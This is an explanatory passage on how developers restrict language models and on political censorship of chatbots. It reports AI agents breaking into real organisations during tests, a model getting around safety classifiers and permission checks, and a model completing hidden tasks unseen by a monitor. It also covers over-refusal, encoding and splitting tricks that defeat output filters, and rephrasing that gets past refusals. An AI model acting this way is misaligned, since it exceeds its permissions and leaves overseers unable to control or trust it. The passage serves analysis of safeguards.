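The classifier in this example also misses ten harmful requests, and a determined person will try again. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success. A developer that hosts its model can reduce this chance by keeping records and closing an account after several alarms. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before people use them on a large scale. Before it launched Fable 5, outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but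 the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training language models from scratch, with and without text about biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled as containing dangerous knowledge. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

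The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and scored no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers observed no loss on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The protection was also unusually hard to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out, and the models still failed to learn much of it. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics. Further training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

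However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer removed. Adding circuit breaking made the models less able to use such passages, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

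These results come from models with 6.9 billion weights, which are small by current standards. For safety, the tests also asked about harmless facts related to biological weapons rather than how to make one. O'Brien and colleagues had to discard many questions that models could answer without knowing any biology, because always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original four-choice test. A much stronger model might work out missing facts from ordinary textbooks, and experiments on small models cannot rule this out.

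Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed information from everyone, including vaccine researchers. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer could keep that information in a separate database and let the model read it only when working for trusted users. This approach would probably work less well for cybersecurity, because a model that learned nothing about how software fails would also be bad at programming.

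### Falling back to a weaker model

Fable passes requests flagged by its classifiers to a weaker model. If the classifiers work, a malicious user is limited to that model's abilities. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, because the classifiers consistently sent those tasks to Opus. Fable therefore gave attackers about as much help as they could already get from Opus.

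A false alarm also harms the user less if it leads to an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. If, for example, an answer from the strong model is worth 10 to a user, an answer from the weaker model 8 and a refusal nothing, each false alarm loses the user 2 instead of 10. The developer could then cause five times as many false alarms for the same total loss. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to give Fable much broader classifiers than it had used before.

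Fable 5 remained highly useful overall. *Behold Mythos!* reports that, with fallback switched on, the model ranked first, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. But some users got no fallback. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal test run through Anthropic's coding tool, blocked questions produced an error message. One such error can halt a larger automated job, according to the write-up.

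When a developer sends blocked requests to a weaker model, users lose less as that model improves. By August, Anthropic was sending Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. But a better weaker model also gives more help to anyone with bad intentions, so the developer eventually has to restrict that model too.

### Dual use and the width of the forbidden band

The classifiers that refused 0.05% of traffic covered a narrow set of topics related to weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it was no longer sure that this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups, not just novices, might use the model for dangerous biology. Its models had also become better at practical scientific work. Mythos 5 could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability helps scientists who use harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy, but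 it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In June, the informal test gave the model 120 multiple-choice questions from school and university subjects. Fable's safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. The safeguards blocked only 11 of the 15 questions on virology, a far more sensitive subject, and none on mathematics, philosophy or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One person's test with 15 questions per subject cannot give precise rates, but its results are consistent with what Anthropic has said about the launch.

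Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the restriction in August. With advice from experts, it rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out more of the harmless uses, then retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students and patients gained the most, since Fable could now help with coursework or explain a lab result. It still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use it for their research.

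Better classifiers can correct mistakes like blocking the question about giraffes, but they cannot eliminate dual use, which means that the same knowledge or skill can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, involved isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. An honest scientist and a poisoner could send the same request, and a classifier could not distinguish them by interpreting the words more accurately.

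Dual use is a smaller problem for nuclear weapons. Few people need to know how to design a warhead, and most of them work for governments, so a developer can block the subject without inconveniencing many customers. Someone who got an answer anyway would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard. Chemical weapons are harder to separate from legitimate work because industry uses many of the same substances, but an attacker still has to obtain the ingredients, then produce and handle the weapons.

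Cyberattacks don't face these physical obstacles. The model's answer can be the weapon, and an attacker can copy it for free and use it from another country. Defenders also need much of the same help. An engineer has to find a flaw before fixing it, and may write a working attack to show that the flaw is serious or to test the fix. The difference between attack and defense is often whether the system's owner gave permission, and a request does not prove that.

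Anthropic partly gets around this by using the form of the software as a clue. Programmers write software as human-readable source code, then usually convert it into binaries that computers run. A company normally has the source code of its own products, but an attacker often has only the binary. Fable 5.1 therefore lets anyone search source code for flaws but blocks the same work on binaries.

This clue is useful but imperfect, because attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and a hospital checking an old medical device may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries.

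Anthropic's tests also suggest that a developer can let people use a new model to find software flaws while blocking most of the danger it adds. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials on a collection of open-source programs, about the same as Opus 5's 79.4%. But it took full control of 17 programs, compared with 4 for Opus 5. In a test on known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working attack in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. Mythos 5.1's advantage was therefore in exploiting flaws, which Fable 5.1 blocks.

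Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every example in Anthropic's own set of harmful requests. They blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's classifiers did, but still more than those on Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose this wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, so customers who upgrade from Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 may find more of their work blocked.

### What the impossibility proofs show

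Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can reliably separate permitted from forbidden outputs. They first consider models that write computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can read any possible program and always determine whether it will behave in a given way, so no filter can correctly judge every program a model might write. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but people who detect malicious software face a similar difficulty in practice.

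Their main proof concerns filters that examine only the model's answer. It has three premises:

1. The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user specifies.
2. A forbidden text remains forbidden in code if the recipient can decode it.
3. The filter does not know which codes the recipient can decode.

For any harmless text and any forbidden text, some code turns one into the other, so the harmless text might be the forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must never let a forbidden text through would therefore have to block every harmless text too. Such a filter must allow everything or nothing.

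The proof shows that a filter of this kind cannot both guarantee safety and remain useful. It does not show how often a filter will fail, and real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result does not cover filters that see both the request and the answer, such as Anthropic's newer classifiers.

They also make an argument that applies more widely. A person can split a forbidden output into parts that each look harmless, request them in separate conversations and then combine them. For example, the components of a malicious program may all have ordinary uses. A filter that judges one conversation at a time has no basis for blocking any of them, however intelligent it is.

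This argument assumes that the person already knows which parts to request and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that supplies single letters, which a person could assemble into a forbidden text only by already knowing the text. Harmless parts may therefore save an expert a lot of time, but a novice may not know how to assemble them.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use access controls and monitoring. A developer that hosts its model can do this because its records let it check an account's requests together instead of one at a time. However, it still cannot see what the same person asks a competitor's model.

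In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider filters that run much faster than the model they protect. They assume that the filter's designers can send the model test prompts but cannot inspect its weights. They also assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. A model with enough time could solve such a puzzle and read a harmful instruction hidden inside, but a faster filter could not distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

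Ball and colleagues prove from these assumptions that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. They also prove that for any model, there exist a second model and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

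Ball and colleagues proved that models with this weakness exist by constructing special ones, which they admit may behave in contrived ways. The theorems therefore do not establish that Claude or GPT has the same weakness. The researchers defend this approach by arguing that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for instance, a thief exploited a flaw that had seemed artificial to take more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

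They conclude that developers cannot achieve safety with filters outside the model. This is convincing if safety means a guarantee for every possible model, but a developer may be satisfied with making attacks rare and difficult. The theorem also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's workings, whereas Anthropic's probes use the model's internal numbers. The theorem therefore does not apply to the probes, but this does not show that they are secure.

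### Agents that go beyond their instructions

The dangers discussed so far come from users who ask for something harmful. An agent, a model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software, can also do harm that nobody requested.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during faulty tests. It also raised its estimate of the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty such incidents had created.

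A classifier that looks for malicious requests cannot prevent this kind of harm when the request is legitimate, so the developer has to monitor what the agent does and limit which systems it can reach. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Anthropic also tested whether the model could complete a hidden task without being detected by another model watching for it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts with its extended reasoning switched off and 13.9% with it on.

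Monitoring every action also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless steps to complete a task and a classifier wrongly stops 0.05% of steps. If the errors are independent, the classifier will interrupt about 39% of such tasks at least once. Someone who asks the same model a few questions a day might go a year without a false alarm.

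## Political censorship of language models

The methods that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. China's government wants its companies to build models that are as good as any in the world and give answers the Communist Party can accept. No other use of AI comes closer to the choice Shultz described, because the controller is a ruler who fears free information but wants the growth the technology may bring.

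### China's rules for chatbots

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI. Developers would have had to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a language model can do. According to a 2025 account by researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, Chinese scholars published proposals to soften the draft while Baidu, which makes the chatbot Ernie Bot, lobbied quietly. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, was published in July 2023 and adopted many of the suggestions.

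The Measures kept the political demands. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before it releases a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by the Slovak research institute CEIAS, describes the assessment. The company submits 2,000 test questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within official limits. It may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords. By November 2025, 611 services had registered.

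These targets amount to an official standard of selectivity. In the payoff model for internet censorship, a restriction that stopped 90% of unwanted use and 5% of wanted use would have a ratio *e*/*s* of 18, compared with about 1.3 for a block on a whole website. But the harmless questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write them. A model could therefore pass the test while refusing many legitimate questions that are close to a forbidden subject.

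The Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that Chinese AI policy alternates between promoting growth and tightening control. Officials regulated AI lightly from 2017 to early 2020, when they believed China was behind. They then tightened control, confident that Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition and that the economy, which grew by 8.4% in 2021, could bear the cost. ChatGPT undermined that confidence in late 2022. Growth had fallen to 3.1%, youth unemployment soon passed 21%, and the government softened its draft rules. Since early 2025, officials have had reasons both to tighten control and to promote growth. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that was comparable with the best American ones, but investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year.

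Four periods in eight years are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the pandemic and a trade war happened in the same years. But the events of 2023 show that Chinese officials thought strict control could leave them without capable models. They dropped the demand for perfect accuracy but kept the ban on subversive answers, which suggests that they expected the political restrictions to do little harm to the models' capabilities.

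They may also have decided that a chatbot's mistakes are less dangerous than social media posts. The researchers point out that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so if it reveals something forbidden about Taiwan, one user reads it, whereas a post can reach millions. The user could publish a screenshot, but existing social media censors could then delete it.

### Where the restrictions enter a model

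Chinese censors have deleted online posts about protests for decades, so the text from the Chinese internet used to train language models contains few accounts of these protests. Developers then filter this text further. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites press reports that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" material and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training.

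Companies then train the model to refuse certain prompts. According to a report that Ball and Hackemann cite, the regulator requires a model to decline 5,000 to 10,000 prompts, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Party. The same report gives the number of test questions as 20,000 to 70,000, far more than the 2,000 in the published standard.

Finally, the company can delete an answer in its app. Ernie Bot responded to some prompts by suggesting a change of subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. Downloading an open-weight model and running it privately avoids this deletion but not the censorship learned in training. According to CEIAS, the study R1dacted found that DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers even when researchers ran the weights on their own machines.

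Censored text also affects models that Chinese officials don't regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), found that commercial models answer the same questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports this result for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. This can happen without the American developers intending it, because their models learned Chinese partly from text that the Chinese government had shaped. People who ask in Chinese may therefore get a more flattering picture of the Party, even outside China.

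### How much the models withhold

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in 100 separate conversations. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. Their program counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

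Baichuan refused to answer 60% of questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

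Such an answer may be worse for a reader than a refusal, which at least shows that something is missing. A student who has never heard of Liu may believe the story about the scientist. It is hard to tell whether a developer caused the error on purpose, because models also produce false claims about people who rarely appear in their training data. Censorship could be responsible in either case, since the developer may have trained the model to avoid Liu, or censors may have removed mentions of him from the Chinese internet years earlier.

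Pan and Xu also tried to separate the effect of regulation from the effect of Chinese training data. If the data alone explained the refusals, a Chinese model should refuse much less in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. ChatGLM, the least restrictive Chinese model, came out before the Measures took effect. This fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain why it was less restrictive. Pan and Xu therefore do not claim to have proved that regulation was the cause.

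Counting refusals misses answers that leave out information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examines both refusals and omissions. The researchers prompted 14 models from China, Russia, the West and Israel with "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals. To find omissions, the researchers had another model check whether each answer mentioned, for example, that the person had committed a recognised international crime. They counted a silent omission when a model didn't mention a crime that at least 80% of the models did.

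The two Russian models refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's model Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look open. Google's Gemini, with its ordinary safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other rich countries. Models from democracies can therefore also refuse to discuss politicians at home, although a company trying to avoid false claims about an election has a different reason from one protecting a ruling party.

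The evidence on omissions is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a crime that 80% of the models mentioned, and most of the models used to set this standard were Western. Wenxiaoyan also tended to write shorter answers, which leave out more information of all kinds.

Neither study shows exactly what the restrictions target. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested this in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) by changing one detail of a request at a time. They wrote 216 lawful, peaceful political requests from an ordinary citizen. Some asked for help organising people, such as for a petition or a strike, and others asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. Half supported the government's policy and half opposed it. Each request had three versions, set in China, a democracy and an invented place, which differed only in the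 place names and the word for the government.

The following table gives the percentage of English requests that the models refused.

| Developers | Set in China | Set in a democracy | Set in an invented place | Organising others | Acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (four models) | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 | 59.7 | 32.6 |
| American (four models) | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 | 0.5 |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in Canadian cities but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese ones. Chinese models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 41.7% of requests from citizens who wanted to criticise it on their own. King, Pan and Roberts found a similar pattern on social media, where censors worried more about collective action than about complaints. American models showed weaker versions of both effects,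 so Chinese regulation cannot be the only cause.

The models were much less selective than the human censors, who left informative criticism online. Liu and colleagues point out that a model discards this information when it refuses to help write such criticism. They suggest that companies' models may refuse too often because the government punishes companies more for a forbidden answer than for an unnecessary refusal. However, the loss of information is smaller than it looks, because citizens can still write their complaints without help, and the refused requests still reach the company's servers.

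Asking in Chinese changed how the models restricted their answers. They deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. The gap in outright refusals between requests about China and requests about other countries was about 62 percentage points in English and 20 in Chinese. An auditor who counted only refusals would therefore underestimate how restricted the models were in Chinese.

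### Whether the damage stays local

A government that censors a model might damage the model's reasoning in general, because training it to deny well-documented facts could make it less careful with evidence on every subject. The damage might instead be limited to forbidden subjects and questions that resemble them. The dictator's dilemma would be much more severe if the damage were general, because political control would then weaken China's engineering and science.

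Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap in refusal rates between Chinese and American models on 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about top leaders and regulations, and the answers were similar in length. This supports the view that censorship affects only sensitive topics, since a generally damaged model should do badly on these questions too. But it is a weak test of reasoning, because all 30 questions concerned Chinese politics, and a model can answer at length without refusing and still reason badly.

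Liu and colleagues obtained better evidence by asking the Chinese models to classify political requests instead of helping with them. Three of the four completed the task, and they correctly identified 95.2% of the criticism that did not involve organising anyone. These models could therefore distinguish criticism from organising, even though they often refused to help with either. CEIAS describes a similar result by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning that were missing from its final answer. In these cases, the restrictions changed what the models told users without removing the underlying knowledge.

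Chinese models also do well on tests of coding, mathematics and reasoning, so political restrictions cannot have caused a very large general loss of ability. They may have caused a small one, but nobody can observe how good the same models would have been without them. American limits on chip exports also held Chinese developers back, so a remaining gap with American models would not show how much censorship reduced the models' abilities. To measure the loss directly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the restrictions, and compare the two on unrelated work. O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison for biological threats and saw no loss on unrelated tests, but their models were small and the forbidden subject was much narrower than politics.

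Even narrow censorship can block more than the censor intended. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that the cause was a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong, which a tourist would have no way to guess. However, this is a single anecdote, and their explanation is a guess.

In April 2026, a CEIAS researcher looked for spillover more systematically by asking four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, including Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine to political opposition. Claude then rated how far each answer replaced material about the country with material about China. Excluding answers about Taiwan, Claude flagged 551 of 5,760 English answers as seriously affected. For example, when asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi began with Australia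 and then praised the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

The subject of a question mattered more than the country it was about. On politically sensitive subjects, Kimi switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Questions about geography, education and most economic matters got normal answers. On the ten subjects where official messages were most common, their average rate across all four models rose from 24% in English to 59% in Chinese. Taiwan was an exception, since even a question about its national dish could prompt a statement that the island belongs to China.

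These rates are uncertain because the researcher asked each question only once in each language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to various hosts, which may add their own instructions. But the pattern is informative because the Chinese government gains little when a model cannot describe press freedom in Kenya. A restriction written for Chinese politics had spread to politics in general, apparently because the models reacted to the topic.

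According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19% of the time. Including politically sensitive details in the request, such as that the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe weaknesses by up to 50%. If that increase is relative to the 19%, the rate would rise to about 28% at most.

This would be evidence that political censorship can damage a model's work outside politics, since the programming task was the same. But CrowdStrike sells security products, and its "up to" figure describes the worst case. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it. If it holds, a censored model could write excellent code for a company that never mentions Tibet but poor code for an organisation whose name or location triggers the restriction.

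Most of the evidence therefore suggests that censorship mainly affects a model's answers on the forbidden subjects and on a wide, unpredictable range of related ones. This does little harm to most commercial work. Suppose that 1% of all requests touch a sensitive subject and that the model fails on 60% of them. Users would then lose only 0.6% of the model's answers. A historian or a diplomat might lose most of the answers they wanted, but the Chinese government may intend much of that loss.

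### How repression weakens an AI censor

Governments also use AI to censor what people write to each other. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) gives an example from September 2025, when a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about living to 150. A user of the messaging service WeChat joked about it to a colleague. The message vanished from the sender's phone, and the colleague never received it.

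The political scientist Eddie Yang thinks that the more a government represses people, the worse its AI becomes at recognising dissent. He first called this problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". An AI censor learns from examples of what people have written. If people expect punishment, they keep quiet or write in coded language, so the examples contain less information about what they think.

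This is Wintrobe's dilemma applied to machine learning. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that authoritarian governments already try to find out what frightened citizens believe by running secret opinion polls and setting up petition systems. Yang argues that AI does not free them from this problem.

Fear can leave a classifier with too few examples to learn from. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a classifier needs 50 examples to learn that a new phrase is a call to protest, and that people who feel free use the phrase once in every 10,000 posts. A million posts then contain about 100 examples, which is enough. If fear makes people use the phrase only a tenth as often, a million posts contain about 10, and the classifier will probably miss it.

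Yang tested the argument with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. The AI censored less accurately when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand, according to his abstract, as reported in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). In *Authoritarianism could poison AI*, Yang adds that better algorithms, more computing power or more data will not solve the problem. More data would help in the example above, where ten million posts would supply 100 uses of the phrase, but it cannot help with opinions that nobody dares to write down.

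A government could also take examples from countries where people speak freely. Law thinks this would help only partly, because Chinese people on a censored platform use different slang and allusions from people on X or Facebook. He advises Chinese speakers abroad to write plainly, so that censors do not learn coded language from them. Companies still employ people to judge the ambiguous posts that AI systems pass on to them.

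Yang's argument applies less strongly to a censored chatbot. A developer that wants its model to avoid discussing Tiananmen can have another model write thousands of forbidden questions, as Anthropic's researchers did for chemical weapons, instead of relying on citizens to supply them. This works for subjects the censor already knows about. It would not have covered the blank sheets of paper that Chinese protesters held up in 2022, because a blank sheet became a political statement only when people began to use it as one.

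*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes a trade-off in systems that predict threats. If officials set the threshold low, they punish harmless people and provoke anger, and if they set it high, they miss real opponents. The article claims that China responds by tightening and then abruptly loosening control. Commercial safeguard classifiers have the same trade-off. It is permanent, but a more accurate classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds. Repression can prevent this improvement by spoiling the data that the classifier needs.

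### Steering Grok

Political control of a model can also happen in a democracy. Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on his social network, X. Ball and Hackemann report that Musk announced he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as left-wing violence and gender, and that the model's tone soon changed. They also write that xAI deliberately realigned Grok to promote Musk's political agenda, including claims of a white genocide in South Africa. When Grok began raising that subject in unrelated conversations in May 2025, however, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

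In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and said it had removed the instructions responsible, which had encouraged Grok not to worry about offending people. Those few sentences concerned Grok's tone but affected far more than that. Like the Chinese models that recited slogans when asked about Australia, Grok shows that people who steer a model towards a political attitude may not be able to predict how widely the model will apply it.

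The owner of a hosted model can evidently change the political slant of its answers for every user quickly and without a new law. But Grok's answers were visible on a public website, journalists were free to report them, and users who disliked them could switch to another chatbot. Chinese users have fewer of these protections because China blocks ChatGPT and every legal alternative has to satisfy the same regulator.

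Elected governments can also try to influence models. Ball and Hackemann say the Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. Users could still compare the results if several governments or owners pushed in different directions, but competition between companies would no longer protect anyone if a single government could impose one set of answers on all of them.

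### Does AI undermine censors or equip them?

Truex cites Berg's *Wall Street Journal* article "AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism" as an example of the optimistic view that chatbots are difficult to censor and so may empower citizens and undermine dictatorships.

There is good evidence that current censorship of models lets some forbidden content through. A capable model has to learn from an enormous range of text, and DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning shows that a model can retain facts it is meant to withhold. Liu and colleagues also ran a program that rephrased refused requests in up to 64 ways while keeping their meaning. On a separate set of 144 requests about authoritarian politics, it got answers to 74.5% of the English requests that Chinese models had first refused. This result is preliminary, and an automated search can try more phrasings than most people would.

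Leaks of banned information do not subvert a government on their own, because the effort of getting around a chatbot's censorship still stops most people. Someone who already knows about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre may enjoy tricking a chatbot into describing it, but learns little. A teenager who has never heard of the massacre will not think to rephrase a question about it. A chatbot also answers in private, so it does not show users that millions of others share their grievance, and that knowledge can lead people to rebel.

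Berg's side has a better argument if useful models need intellectual freedom, because Chinese developers might then have to choose between the best models and the safest answers. Officials softened the rules in 2023, which shows that they take this possibility seriously. So far, though, Chinese companies have built technically strong models under heavy political restrictions, and the damage researchers have measured is mostly confined to politics.

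Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building tools for censors. Filtering data, training a model on human preferences and screening its answers work the same way whether the forbidden subject is how to build a bomb or the history of a massacre. Whether these methods lead to safety or oppression depends on who chooses the forbidden subjects, and each improvement makes the methods more useful for both.

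The three kinds of method differ in how hard they are to misuse. Filtering the training data changes a model most deeply, but only an organisation able to train a model from scratch can do it. Further training requires access to the weights but less computing power, and users can get round it with clever prompts. Screening a running model is easy and cheap, and anyone who controls the servers can change the rules quickly. This makes a hosted model especially convenient for a government that wants to forbid a new subject at short notice, such as the day after a protest.

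One objection is that political censorship is a harder technical problem than blocking information about weapons. An innocent phrase can become subversive overnight, while instructions for making a nerve agent stay dangerous for years. Safety researchers have mostly tried to block narrow subjects without affecting anything else, and a method that does this well may fail when officials want to suppress irony, allusion and every unwelcome comparison. But a government can accept more blocking of harmless content than a commercial developer could, because it doesn't risk losing customers to a competitor.

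Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop. They propose competition between many models, better ways for outsiders to check how a developer has trained its model, public education, and more attention to misuse from researchers. Competition and outside checks would help users in a country like the United States but would do little in China, where the state can ban competitors and license the auditors.

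The leaks that give Berg's side hope may also be temporary. In the rephrasing test, the American models Claude and Gemini resisted rephrased requests far better than the Chinese models did, even though some Chinese models refused more often at first. If Chinese developers adopt methods similar to the American companies' and use them to protect political refusals, their models will leak less without necessarily becoming worse at anything the government values.

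## Whether powerful models stay in few hands

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, only Anthropic could decide who used it. On 1 December, 175 days later, Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that Fable 5 was the first publicly available model to reach Ergo's level of general ability. Anthropic still controls Fable 5, but anyone can now download a model of roughly the same ability.

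Vetting, refusals and classifiers control only the model they protect. They do not stop people from getting the same capability, such as writing a working attack on a web browser, from another model. If a restriction stops 80% of harmful use, but half of the people it stops then find an equally good unrestricted model, it prevents only 40% of the harm. Legitimate users who stay with the restricted model still lose as much as they would if nobody had switched.

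A capability can spread because a developer publishes a model's weights, because someone steals or leaks them, because a rival trains its own model on the first model's answers, or because a rival works out how to build an equally good model.

### Published weights

Some developers publish their models' weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how users can run these models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Researchers can also study the models' internals.

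A developer that releases a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, bans and recall, and users can often undo the model's refusal training. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But according to The Decoder, British and American government testers found similarly weak safeguards in another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which helped them develop attacks without refusing.

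Any defence has to come before publication. A developer can test the model and keep the weights private if the results are bad, or filter dangerous material out of the training data, which worked well in O'Brien and colleagues' small models. A government could forbid publication, but only by its own companies. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ban would also take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

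### Theft and leaks

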